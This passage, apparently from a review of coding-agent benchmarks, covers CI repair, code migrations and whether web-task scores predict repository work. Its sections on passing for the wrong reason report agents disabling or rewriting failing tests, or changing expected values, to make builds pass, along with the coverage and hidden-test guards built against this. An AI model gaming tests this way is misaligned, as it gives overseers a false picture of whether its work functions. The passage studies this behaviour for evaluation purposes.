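Without past repairs, the agents did about as well as GPT-5-mini did in the fixed procedure. The models and the selection of failures differ, but this suggests that freedom to explore the repository is not enough. Knowledge of what usually goes wrong in a project seems to help more, provided that someone has separated the problems first. When the agents received repair plans drawn from the same history without that separation, success was slightly lower than with no history (18.4% and 17.9%).

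The size of the gain is uncertain. With MiniMax-M2.5, mini-SWE-agent gained 12.3 points over all 408 failures but only 4.5 on the random sample of 200, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. It must therefore have gained about 20 points on the remaining 208, which is surprisingly far from 4.5 for a random split.

RETRACE raises the best published score on this benchmark to about a third, but it doesn't show how well the strongest agents would do. The models were cheap, at 5 to 14 cents per failure with RETRACE, and the agents couldn't see the result of a full run and try again. The developers made a median of three commits between the failing run and the passing one, so they often didn't get everything right on the first try either.

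RETRACE also helps explain why these repairs are hard. The developers' patches average 10.5 files and 240 lines, far more than in SWE-bench, but a few very large patches raise the averages. The median is three files and 24 lines, and some of those lines may be unrelated to the failure. The number of separate problems may matter more than the size of the patch. Under RETRACE's labels, 83.7% of the failures involve more than one type of problem, and the median is three types. By the compounding formula, an agent that fixed each problem 60% of the time would get a pipeline with three problems to pass only 22% of the time.

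But those labels differ greatly from the original ones. Type-checking errors rose from two to 243 and syntax errors fell from 68 to 14, although the benchmark had lost only two failures. Muna, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues don't explain the change. The new labels may include problems that the first failing step had hidden. The success rates by type are therefore only a rough guide.

### Repairs that pass for the wrong reason

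Google's agent for fixing failing tests shows what may be possible with more feedback. It has up to 30 minutes to revise its fix and rerun the tests. Ziftci and colleagues report that, in everyday use, it produced a fix for 421,818 of the 781,874 changes it attempted, or 54%. This is far above the 13% for test failures in CI-Repair-Bench, but Google's agent had easier cases because filters had already removed 70% of the changes with failing tests, including those with build failures and those with tests known to be unreliable.

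A passing test also doesn't prove that the repair is right. The agent's instructions mention "updating expected values in tests" as a possible fix, so the agent can make a test pass by changing what the test expects. This is sometimes correct, because the developer meant to change the behaviour and the test is out of date, but at other times it would hide a bug.

A patch that compiles may still be wrong, because a model can often get code to compile by deleting the line that causes the error. *ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 compilation errors from the CI records of four large C and C++ projects. GPT-5 got the code to compile 73% of the time, but only 41% of its patches were valid repairs that kept the program's intended behaviour.

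To separate the two effects of CI, researchers could run each project's whole pipeline on agents' patches for ordinary issues, then give the agent the log and another attempt. The first run would show how many defects the hidden tests had missed, and the second how many of the new failures the agent could fix with the log.

### Many changes to the same code

Because a pipeline checks every change, it can also show whether earlier work has made later work harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over a series of changes to the same code. In each of the 100 tasks, agents start from an old version of a Python project and work toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent looks at which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent then changes the code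 to meet them.

After each round, the code gets a score between −1 and 1. If it passes more tests than at the start, the score is the share of the gap to the later version that the agents have closed. If it passes fewer, the score is minus the share of the original passes that they have lost. The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average:

EvoScore = (γ·*a*₁ + γ²·*a*₂ + … + γᴺ·*a*ₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

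Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the scores for the N rounds, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose the old version passes 100 tests and the later one passes 200. If the agents' code passes 150, 90 and 180 tests after three rounds, the scores are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.8. Their plain average is 0.4, but with γ = 2 the EvoScore is 0.5. If the order were reversed, the average would still be 0.4, but the EvoScore would be 0.37.

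Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight families: Claude, GPT, GLM, Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Doubao. Claude Opus models had the highest EvoScores, and newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

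Agents might break less in normal use, because SWE-CI doesn't let either agent run tests. If they break an old test, they learn of it only in the next round, whereas a developer would usually find out within minutes. The benchmark also lacks a full CI pipeline. It scores the code with tests alone, in one prepared environment, and uses only stretches of history in which the project's dependencies didn't change, so it is better evidence of how well agents maintain code over time than of whether their patches would pass CI.

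### CI and the fate of agents' pull requests

Agents' pull requests on GitHub go through the projects' real pipelines. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues analysed 33,596 of them, written by five agents, in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). Maintainers merged 71.5%. The unmerged ones tended to have more failed checks, changed lines and changed files, and the difference was clearest for failed checks. In a random pair of one unmerged and one merged pull request, the chance that the unmerged one has more failed checks is 24 percentage points higher than the chance that it has fewer. For changed files, the difference is 10 points.

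Ehsani and colleagues also estimated how each factor was related to merging, holding the others constant. Each additional failed check was associated with 15% lower odds of merging, enough to lower a 71.5% chance to about 68%. Their published coefficient implies that ten additional files were associated with only about 1% lower odds. A fix that touches many files may still be more likely to fail a check, and this estimate would attribute the resulting drop in merging to the failed check. Developers may also give agents changes to many files only when the work is simple.

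Rejection is a poor measure of whether an agent's code worked, because failed checks are not the main reason pull requests go unmerged. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 unmerged agent pull requests and found that 228 had received no meaningful human attention, 142 duplicated other work and 99 had failed CI or tests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports visible technical failures in 35.7% of 353 rejected pull requests and no discernible reason in 33.1%. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 21 rejected bug fixes had failed CI, and in 23 cases the agent had malfunctioned or produced nothing useful.

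Passing CI doesn't guarantee a merge either. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) examined 61,837 workflow runs started by pull requests from the same collection. Copilot's runs succeeded 93% of the time and Devin's 77%, yet Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers merged only 43% of Copilot's pull requests and 54% of Devin's. The success rates are per run, not per pull request, and some workflows may check very little. Shah and colleagues had only 37 runs for Claude and 180 for Codex, too few for a fair comparison.

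### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Maintainers can also find faults that no automatic check covers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they would also have rejected about a third of the developers' original fixes, which the projects had merged.

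The maintainers objected to poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the reported problem. They had to review the patches without CI results because the old versions of the projects could no longer run their pipelines. A working pipeline would probably have caught some of the damage and the simpler style errors, but it would have missed needlessly long code and any mistake that the project's tests don't cover.

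The agents had only one attempt at each patch, while a human contributor can usually respond to a failed check or a reviewer's comment. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of passing patches that maintainers would reject may be quite different now.

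## Migrations and large refactorings

A migration moves existing code to a new language version, library or framework, and a refactoring reorganises code. Both are meant to preserve the code's behaviour. Agents' success rates on such work range from about 5% when replacing a project's whole technology to more than 70% when moving Java projects to a newer version of the language. The hardest part seems to be reproducing undocumented behaviour. Making many edits is less of a problem when they are alike.

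Unlike an ordinary issue, which describes something wrong, a migration starts from a working program and succeeds if users notice no difference. Migrations often require many edits, some of them repetitive, because every use of a changed function may need the same update. One missed call or pair of incompatible packages can stop the whole project from building.

### One library upgrade, step by step

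Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, built a benchmark called DepBench from 203 real library upgrades. In each case a bot had raised a library's version number, and developers then had to adapt the project. One of their examples is js-wacz, a JavaScript project that moved from version 8 to version 10 of glob, a library that finds files by name pattern. In simplified form, the main changes were:

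```diff
# package.json
-  "glob": "8.1.0"
+  "glob": "10.3.3"

# index.js, the import
-import glob from 'glob'
+import { globSync } from 'glob'

# index.js, the call
-glob.sync(path)
+globSync(path)
```

The bot edited the build file, which lists the libraries the project needs, and the lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package. Those edits alone would break the program, because version 10 no longer offers `glob.sync` in its old form. A developer changed the import and the call. The tests also used `glob.sync`, to count the files they expected to find, so they needed the same change. A project with 40 such calls would need to edit each one.

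Luo and colleagues kept a task only if four checks gave the right result. The old code had to pass with the old library. With the new library and the updated tests, the old code had to fail and the developers' repaired code had to pass. The repaired code also had to fail with the old library, so that an agent couldn't pass without doing the upgrade.

### Moving Java projects to a newer version

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MigrationBench*, collected 5,102 projects that work on Java 8 and selected 300 of the more demanding ones to test the move to Java 17. May, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *FreshBrew*, used 228 projects that build on Java 8 but fail on Java 17. In both benchmarks, the project must build on Java 17 and pass its existing tests, and the agent must not have disabled any of them. The table shows the share of projects that passed each successive check:

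| Check | MigrationBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | FreshBrew, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | 97.7% | 79.8% |
| The tests also pass | – | 63.2% |
| The tests also appear intact | 71.7% | 52.3% |

Both models date from 2025, and the best result on FreshBrew was 52.3%. Part of the gap between the benchmarks comes from the choice of projects. May and colleagues found 6,554 projects that built on Java 8, and 73% of these also built on Java 17 without changes. FreshBrew excludes that 73%, while MigrationBench has no such filter.

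Liu and colleagues also set a stricter goal, in which every library must be at its latest major version. Claude met this goal in 15.3% of projects when prompted only to move to Java 17. The rate rose to 45.7% when it was also told to use the newest libraries, and to 53.3% when it could look up which versions those were. The 15.3% is therefore a poor measure of ability, because nobody had asked the agent to upgrade the libraries.

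Larger projects were harder in both benchmarks. In FreshBrew, every model's success fell as projects had more dependencies, more lines of code and more tests, though these usually rise together. Liu and colleagues also tested the agent against the stricter goal on a sample of their full collection, in which projects average 7,700 lines. It succeeded on 72.8% of that sample, compared with 53.3% of the 300 selected projects, which average 22,400 lines. Size can't explain the whole difference, because experts chose those 300 partly for their difficulty.

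### Passing by switching off the tests

An agent told to make a build succeed can do so by disabling whatever is failing. In FreshBrew, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the DaisyDiff project to build by editing the build file to exclude its two failing tests. On another project, GPT-4.1 rewrote a test so that it would be skipped on newer versions of Java.

MigrationBench guards against this by comparing the names of the test methods before and after the migration and requiring at least as many tests to run. An agent could still pass both checks by keeping a test's name and deleting its contents. FreshBrew measures coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, and rejects a migration if coverage falls by more than five percentage points. May and colleagues chose this limit after examining 50 migrations, in which legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points. The rule rejected about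 25 of Gemini's 144 apparent successes.

Coverage can also reveal broken code. In one project, o3-mini's migration left out a component that tracks orders. The program logged the error and kept running, so the test passed, but coverage dropped because much of the code no longer ran. But some cheating lowers coverage by less than five points, and a test that runs the code without checking the result doesn't lower it at all.

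Neither guard helps much when a project has few tests. The 300 projects in MigrationBench have a median of about 7,400 lines of code and 8.5 tests, so an agent could change a lot of a project's behaviour without failing any tests. FreshBrew includes only projects whose tests cover at least half the lines.

DepBench's evaluators guard against test tampering more simply, by adding their own hidden tests after the agent finishes. Agents weakened or bypassed tests in 71 of the 1,262 failed runs.

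### Missed edits and changed behaviour

The best of ten combinations of model and scaffold on DepBench, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, completed 49.3% of the upgrades. None of the ten completed 65 of the 203 tasks. Luo and colleagues had language models label the failed runs, with more than one label allowed:

| Problem | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent missed some of the necessary changes | 36.5% |
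| The adapted code ran but behaved wrongly | 31.5% |
| The agent misdiagnosed what the upgrade had broken | 28.6% |
| Packages failed to install or the build setup failed | 17.0% |

The models often assigned different labels, so the order of the top three problems is uncertain, but installation and build setup seem to be less common.

An upgrade can change behaviour without renaming any function. In an upgrade of ArcadeDB, a database, the new version of the query engine raises an error when a sum exceeds the largest number it can store, and the hidden test checks for that error. The engine's upgrade guide describes this change, but searching the code for outdated calls would not reveal it.

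Some changes may count as missed only because the tests are strict. One project used a GitLab library whose identifiers changed from ordinary integers to 64-bit ones. Two agents updated part of the code and converted the identifiers back to ordinary integers elsewhere. The hidden tests rejected this, and Luo and colleagues present it as a typical incomplete migration. Yet the library's migration guide, which they quote, allows converting the identifiers back. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of rewrites into other languages, reduces this risk by testing programs only through their external interfaces.

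Luo and colleagues then told agents to read the migration guide, update every affected part of the repository and test the result. This raised GPT-5.5's successes in Copilot CLI from 100 to about 115, and in Codex from 99 to about 105. The smaller gain could easily be due to chance, but the larger one suggests that agents missed some of the edits because they weren't thorough enough.

### Replacing a whole technology

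*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent must replace a project's language, framework, platform or build tools throughout, for example by rewriting a C library in Rust. Agents had 6 to 30 hours per task. Ordinary tests can't grade this work, because an unchanged repository passes all of them.

Hong and colleagues therefore graded each migration in three stages. A language model first compared the old and new code to check that the old technology was gone. The evaluators then ran thousands of checks per task, using outputs recorded from the original program. Finally, six other agents each had an hour to find an input on which the two versions behaved differently. A migration was accepted only if it passed every check and none of the six agents found a difference.

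Only 28 of 520 runs met this standard, and 13 of the 20 tasks had no accepted solution. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, had five accepted migrations out of 20. Each percentage in the table is a share of the runs that had passed the previous stage:

| What the agent replaced | Runs | Migration carried out | All recorded checks passed | No difference found | Runs accepted |
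|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 81% | 54% | 18% | 6 |
| Platform | 78 | 58% | 38% | 24% | 4 |
| Framework | 182 | 73% | 19% | 56% | 14 |
| Language | 182 | 55% | 12% | 33% | 4 |

Of the 340 runs that carried out the migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the recorded checks, but only 26% passed them all. When moving a website from the Vue framework to React, four models each failed only one of 21,769 checks, and it was the same one. The original site's home page ends up at the address `/#/`, but in their versions it stayed at `/`, which breaks old bookmarks and shared links. Vue had handled this in the original, so an agent that translated only the project's own code would miss it.

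The verifying agents found subtler differences, such as one in a program that stores software packages, where an extra space in a request's header sent the request to a different part of the new version. Some developers would accept a migration with a flaw like that, so the 5.4% acceptance rate reflects a very strict standard.

Hong and colleagues also report that 30 runs passed every recorded check by skipping the migration. That description is too harsh for at least five of them, which rewrote a C program in Rust. The grader rejected these rewrites because they followed the C code statement by statement and kept its manual memory management. This defeats much of the purpose of moving to Rust, but it is a flaw in the new code's design rather than a skipped migration.

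### Repetitive and varied edits

The number of files is a poor guide to difficulty when an agent has to make the same edit in each one. *SWE-Bench ProMax* includes a refactoring of F Prime, NASA's flight software framework, that moves code from one shared header file to another. It changes 244 files but only about 1,100 lines, or four to five per file. Once the agent has found the right replacement, a short script can make most of the edits. Those edits will tend to succeed or fail together, so the compounding formula overstates the risk. When the edits vary, the agent has to decide on each one separately, and success on one is weaker evidence that the next will succeed.

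Most migrations need both repetitive edits and edits that require judgement about the particular project. OpenRewrite, a tool that applies fixed rules to code, can make only the repetitive ones. In FreshBrew, it got 54.4% of the 228 projects to compile on Java 17, but only 7.0% passed their tests. The remaining work required judgement, though the tool also failed to process 69 of the projects at all.

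ProMax has 170 refactorings from 70 repositories in Python, Java, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Rust. The average refactoring changes 11.5 source files and 262 lines. ProMax rewrites the task descriptions and removes tests that are too strict or check unstated requirements. It tests GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, each in two scaffolds. GPT-5.2 had the best result, solving 41.2% of the tasks in OpenHands, but it solved only 21.8% in mini-SWE-agent. The paper tests no newer models, so these rates don't show what current agents can do.

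Agents often updated the central files and stopped before reaching the less obvious ones. In the largest tenth of the tasks, the developers changed about 20 files or more, whereas the corresponding figure for the two models examined was about ten. Sorting the tasks by how similar the edits within each task are would show whether agents mostly miss places that need a change they have already made elsewhere or places that need a different one.

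### Release-sized changes

Some benchmarks combine many varied changes in a single task. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the release notes for a new version of a Python project and asks them to implement everything in it. The 48 tasks come from seven projects and require changes to 21 files and 611 lines on average. Unlike migrations, they involve adding features and fixing bugs as well as preserving old behaviour. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of them, compared with 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Agents have since reached 97% on Verified, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026), so the SWE-EVO rates are probably out of date too.

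The highest success rate on SWE-EVO is unclear. Le and colleagues name GPT-5.4 as the best model, at 25%, but their results also list 39.6% for GLM-4.7 in SWE-agent. They also say that about 64% of the tasks were not solved by any agent, which would limit every score to about 36%. They may have left the GLM runs out of that analysis.

The unsolved tasks combined 14.8 pull requests on average, while the easiest group averaged 1.7. By the compounding formula, an agent that completed each pull request 90% of the time would finish all 15 about 21% of the time. Much of the difficulty could therefore come from the number of pull requests in each task.

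*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the size of a change from the state of the code it starts from. It divides the history of seven projects into 98 milestones, which are groups of related changes to an average of 27.4 files. In one condition, the agent starts every milestone from the developers' code, and in the other it builds on its own earlier work, much as in SWE-CI. The score gives partial credit for new tests that pass and deducts credit for old tests that break.

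Frontier models scored over 80% when they started from the developers' code, but at most 38.0% when they built on their own code. No model building on its own code fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. The milestones were the same in both conditions, so the number of files can't explain the drop. Agents kept adding features that worked, but the damage they did to older ones accumulated. One early bug can fail tests at many later milestones, so a low score late in the sequence doesn't mean the agent is still making new mistakes at the same rate.

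### Why some migrations are easier than small bugs

Hidden behaviour is the best-supported explanation for failed migrations. In SWE Refactor Bench, 252 runs replaced the old technology but failed the recorded checks, and failures at that stage were most common when agents had to rewrite the program's own code. DepBench and ProMax show that missed edits also matter, but agents can find many of them with a search or a compiler.

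Build problems seem to matter less, though these benchmarks probably understate them. SWE Refactor Bench, for instance, supplies the tools for both the old and the new technology in advance. May and colleagues point out that companies may also have outdated private libraries and unusual build systems, which public projects don't represent well.

A migration can be easier than a small bug fix when little behaviour is hidden. The agent has a working program to compare with its own version, and often a guide that lists what changed. The compiler may also point to each outdated call. Nearly three-quarters of the Java 8 projects that May and colleagues checked needed no changes to build on Java 17. *XStack* (2026) describes converting machine-learning code to a new framework on a single graphics processor as nearly solved. The matplotlib resolution bug needed only three added lines, but the agent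 had no working version to copy and had to decide which part of the program was at fault.

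## What results on landing pages and other small web tasks predict

A landing page is a single web page designed to present a product and get visitors to do something, such as sign up or buy. No published study appears to have compared how models do on landing pages with how they do on repository issues. Results on other small web tasks seem to distinguish weak models from strong ones, but they poorly predict which of several strong models will do best in a large codebase.

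### A landing page beside a repository issue

Suppose the web shop wants a landing page for its new gift cards. The agent starts with an empty folder and a short description, and dozens of very different pages would satisfy the owner. To change `parse_price`, however, the agent has to find the function and everything that uses it, and make sure that "3,50" still gives 3.5.

| | Landing page | Repository issue |
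|---|---|---|
| Existing code | None | Often hundreds of thousands of lines |
| Hidden constraints | Few, mainly that the page must not invent facts | Old behaviour, code in other files, the project's conventions |
| Valid answers | Many designs and many wordings | Many ways to write the code, but usually one right behaviour |
| Judge | A person or a model looking at the page | Hidden tests |
| Standard | Better than a rival page, or good marks on several scales | Every test passes |

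Landing page tasks differ from GitHub issues in how the work is graded, which may matter as much as the lack of an existing codebase. A patch can score zero because it missed one caller of a changed function, whereas a clumsy paragraph makes a landing page only slightly worse. Small risks therefore don't compound on a landing page as they do in a fix with several edits.

Landing pages do have some constraints that a prompt may not mention. *LandingAgent* (Baek, Lee et al., 2026) warns that a model may invent product features, customer evidence or performance figures. An agent can avoid this by keeping to the description it was given. In a repository, however, it has to discover many of the constraints by reading code. Cognition says developers often leave requirements unstated, such as reusing existing abstractions and following the repository's conventions.

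### How benchmarks grade small web work

On WebDev Arena, a user types a request, two models each build a web app, and the user votes for the better one. In *WebDev Arena*, Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that best explain who beat whom. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should beat it in about 64% of the votes where the user picks a winner.

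The apps are small. The instructions tell models to put all the code in one file and not to change the dependency files, and half of the requests had 11 tokens or fewer. Landing pages are one category of request, but the most common requests were for copies of well-known products, such as the code editor VS Code. Vichare and colleagues acknowledge that a single file does not reflect real projects. Voters also judge the finished app, so they may not notice code that another developer would struggle to maintain.

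Two other benchmarks use stricter standards. According to Baek and colleagues, Design2Code measures how accurately a model reproduces a real web page in code from a picture of it, while in WebGen-Bench a model has to build a website with several files and an agent runs functional tests on it.

Many of the benchmarks from 2026 also automate the judging. In *WebUIProof* (2026), an agent runs prepared test cases by clicking and typing on each page. *LiveEvalBench* (2026) has separate criteria for each request. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) covers 1,000 requests but leaves out databases, logins and deployment. *WebCraftBench* (2026) reports 85.3% agreement between its automatic scoring and human preferences.

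The choice of judge can greatly change the result. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) compared step-by-step reviews of the same 18 web apps by people and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human reviewers on 86.4% of the steps and GPT-5.2 on 36.1%, while pairs of people agreed on 89% to 94%. An unreliable judge could therefore hide a link between agents' performance on web tasks and on repository tasks, even if both depend on the same abilities.

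Baek and colleagues come closest to a benchmark of landing pages. They reduced 438 real pages to notes on structure and style, which their agent used as references for new pages. They judged the new pages on faithfulness to the product, conciseness, readability, looks and variety of structure. They compared ways of generating a page, not a range of models, so their results can't show whether a model that makes good landing pages also fixes issues well. Judgements about landing pages also vary. The two people who chose the reference pages agreed on 82% of the candidates, and they would have agreed on about 66% by chance.

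### Whether scores and rankings match

Results on small web tasks could predict results on repository issues in three ways. A model could score about the same on both, models could rank in the same order on both, or training that improves a model on one could also improve it on the other. If every model scored 60 points lower on repository issues than on landing pages, the ranking would be the same even though the scores differed.

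Scores on small web tasks don't match scores on changes across several repositories. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) scores several aspects of small web tasks separately, including how well the result responds to the user. On that measure, Qwen 3.8 Max, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 scored between 94% and 99%. On WideSWE, the benchmark of multi-repository changes, models with the same names solved between 20% and 42.5% of the tasks.

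Repository scores can be just as misleading about web work. Tran and colleagues tested models on a benchmark that gives them up to five hours to build a complete web app. They report that MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 42.7 points apart on this benchmark but 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench. Contamination may have narrowed the gap on SWE-bench, but it can't help with an app that nobody has built.

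It is harder to say whether rankings on small web tasks match those on SWE-bench or Pro, because there seems to be no published correlation between the scores. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) treats "web development capability" and the broader "software development capability" as separate things to measure, and calls for evidence on how well benchmarks predict one another.

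The nearest published figures are for writing unit tests, not small web tasks. *XREPOTEST* (2026) compares 12 models' unit-test results with their SWE-bench Verified scores. One of its four measures, the invocation rate, correlated at −0.57 with the Verified scores. A correlation at least that far from zero would occur about one time in 20 if the two were unrelated, so this is weak evidence of a negative relation. But it is a reason not to assume that every coding measure rises with SWE-bench scores.

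### Four models and a test that is nearly full

A small comparison such as SvelteBench can easily mislead. It tests models on Svelte, a framework for building web interfaces out of components such as counters and forms. A model writes a component from a prompt, and automated tests check that it works (Svelte Themes, *Svelte Bench*). Nobody judges the design, so these tasks differ from building landing pages. Most models struggled with the new syntax of Svelte 5 (Khromov, 2025, *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY*), so the benchmark partly measures whether a model has learned that syntax.

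The table lists reported SvelteBench scores next to Cognition's scores for FrontierCode 2.0, whose graders judge much larger changes to open-source projects. The SvelteBench scores are unconfirmed, so they are used here only as a worked example.

| Model | SvelteBench | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.9% | 28.6% |
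| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 26.3% |

The model with the lowest SvelteBench score has the highest FrontierCode score, and the correlation between the two columns is −0.61. These figures don't support the conclusion that models good at small components are worse at large changes.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both score 100% on SvelteBench, although they are 16.5 points apart on FrontierCode. If one of them is also much better at writing components, SvelteBench can't measure the difference.

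Small differences just below the maximum are mostly luck. The four scores are consistent with six, zero, one and zero failures in 90 attempts. Suppose one model fails 0.5% of such attempts and another fails 1.5%. In a test of 90 independent attempts, the better model would score higher only about 60% of the time, and would otherwise tie or lose. Claude Opus 5.5's six failures are less likely to be pure luck, but they could all come from repeated attempts at one component that uses syntax it hasn't learned.

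Four models are also too few to establish a correlation. They can finish in 24 different orders, so two unrelated tests would produce identical or exactly opposite rankings one time in 12. Even a perfect reversal would therefore miss the usual one-in-20 threshold for significance. A correlation at least as far from zero as −0.61 would turn up by chance about 39% of the time.

Removing Claude Opus 5.5 alone also reverses the correlation, from −0.61 to +0.38. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) similarly notes that in a comparison of three models, swapping one pair changes the rank correlation by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

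A different set of four models can give the opposite impression. Across the four models that *JoyFrontBench* and WideSWE have in common, the correlation between visual quality and tasks solved in Claude Code is +0.67. This is no better evidence that models that make good-looking pages also work well across repositories.

### The case for general ability

Stronger models usually do better on most tests, so results on small tasks may still predict results on large ones across a wide range of models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) cites an analysis of 591 models on 12 benchmarks in which one factor explained 85% of the variation in scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that one capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well. If building landing pages and fixing repository issues both depend on that general ability, a model that can't make a working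 landing page is unlikely to be good at fixing issues.

Vibe Code Bench allows a rough test of this, because its apps range from personal tools, such as a habit tracker, to company systems in which different users have different permissions. The table gives Tran and colleagues' results for eight of the 16 models they tested:

| Model | Personal apps (12) | Company tools (16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.9% | 49.4% |
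| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5 | 44.2% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 34.2% | 4.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 34.0% | 13.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 30.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.5% | 1.4% |

The two columns have a rank correlation of 0.83, so scores on the simpler apps predict the models' order on the harder ones fairly well, but they predict the differences between particular models poorly. GPT-5.3-Codex leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 20 points on personal apps but is slightly behind on company tools, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Kimi-K2.5 also disappears. With so few apps of each type, some of these changes are probably due to chance. The comparison also favors the general-ability view more than one with repository issues would, because both columns use the same scaffold, judge and technology.

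A strong relation over all models can coexist with a weak one among the best. If *r* is the correlation over all models, and *u* is the spread of small-task scores among the strong models divided by their spread among all models, the correlation among the strong models is about:

*r*·*u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²·*u*²)

The formula assumes that large-task scores scatter equally widely around the trend at every level of ability. If the correlation over all models is 0.9 and the strong models' small-task scores vary a quarter as much as those of all models, the correlation among the strong models is only about 0.46. Small tasks would then be useful for ruling out weak models but not for choosing among strong ones. Repository benchmarks have the same problem once scores bunch together, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that SWE-bench can no longer rank its top entries.

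Even when votes on small web tasks rank two models in the same order as a repository test, they may understate the gap between them. Arena (2026), which now runs the WebDev leaderboard, rated Claude Fable 5 at 1654 and GLM-5.2 at 1593 in June 2026. On the usual rating scale, Claude should win only about 59% of the votes that name a winner. On a test of building whole repositories, Claude Fable 5 solved 65.3% of the tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 22.2%.

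The rankings may also differ somewhat. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a second factor, common in Claude models, that combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. Vision should matter more when a judge looks at a page than when hidden tests check a patch. Rankings can differ even between types of small website. In WebDev Arena, DeepSeek-R1 did much better on job boards than on portfolio sites.

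### Building from nothing can be harder

Coding tasks that start from an empty folder can still be hard. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a written specification and an empty workspace and asked for a complete, working project. The original projects had a median of about 7,400 lines of code. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing every hidden test on 67.7% of the 186 tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did worst, with 11.7%.

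Unfair tests are unlikely to explain most of these failures. An audit of 744 attempts found that correcting faults in the tasks would turn only 16 failures into successes. The agents also took about as many turns as they do on DeepSWE, where they must explore existing code before adding a feature. Planning and building a whole project seems to offset the effort saved by having no existing code to explore. Landing pages are therefore probably easy because they are small and judged by a loose standard, not because the agent starts with an empty workspace.

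*Multi-step SWE*, from November 2026, includes both starting points in one benchmark. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, and the agent starts each request from the code it left after the previous one. The agent solves a task only if it completes every step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of nine models, solving 18.5% of the tasks, although it passed 56.8% of the steps.

The benchmark has 34 tasks that start from an empty or skeleton workspace and 35 that start from an existing codebase. It reports solve rates by type of work instead of by starting point:

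| Type of work | Starting point | Tasks | Solve rate over nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a library faster | Existing code | 18 | 15.0% |
| Migration | Existing code | 13 | 13.9% |
| Adding features | 14 from scratch, 4 with existing code | 18 | 5.1% |
| Following a standard through its versions | From scratch | 20 | 2.9% |

These figures narrow down the missing comparison. No matter how the successes on the feature tasks were divided, the models solved 1.7% to 4.4% of the tasks that began from scratch and 12.9% to 15.5% of those that began with existing code.

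The two groups contain different work, so this result doesn't show that existing code makes tasks easier. A from-scratch task may begin with writing an interpreter for the Lua programming language and continue through four later versions of it. A migration begins with a working program whose behaviour the agent can copy, and only the migration tasks allowed access to the public internet. The starting points also matter less as a task goes on, because after the first step of a from-scratch task the agent has a codebase to maintain. The reference solution for one such step is about 42,000 lines long.

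Model rankings carry over better than solve rates. The nine models' rankings on the from-scratch version tasks and on the migrations have a correlation of about 0.8. But five of the nine tie on the version tasks, with one success each in 80 runs, so those tasks are too hard to separate the weaker models, just as SvelteBench is too easy to separate the stronger ones. The from-scratch tasks are also all databases, interpreters and network software, so the correlation shows only that results on one kind of very large project can predict results on another.

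### Whether training on one helps with the other

Improvement on one kind of coding task can carry over to others. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. The model then scored higher on all six outside benchmarks, rising from 60.1% to 64.8% on Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. In earlier work, the same group trained a model on office tasks with no software engineering, and its Pro score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. All three work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in showing that such tasks are useful.

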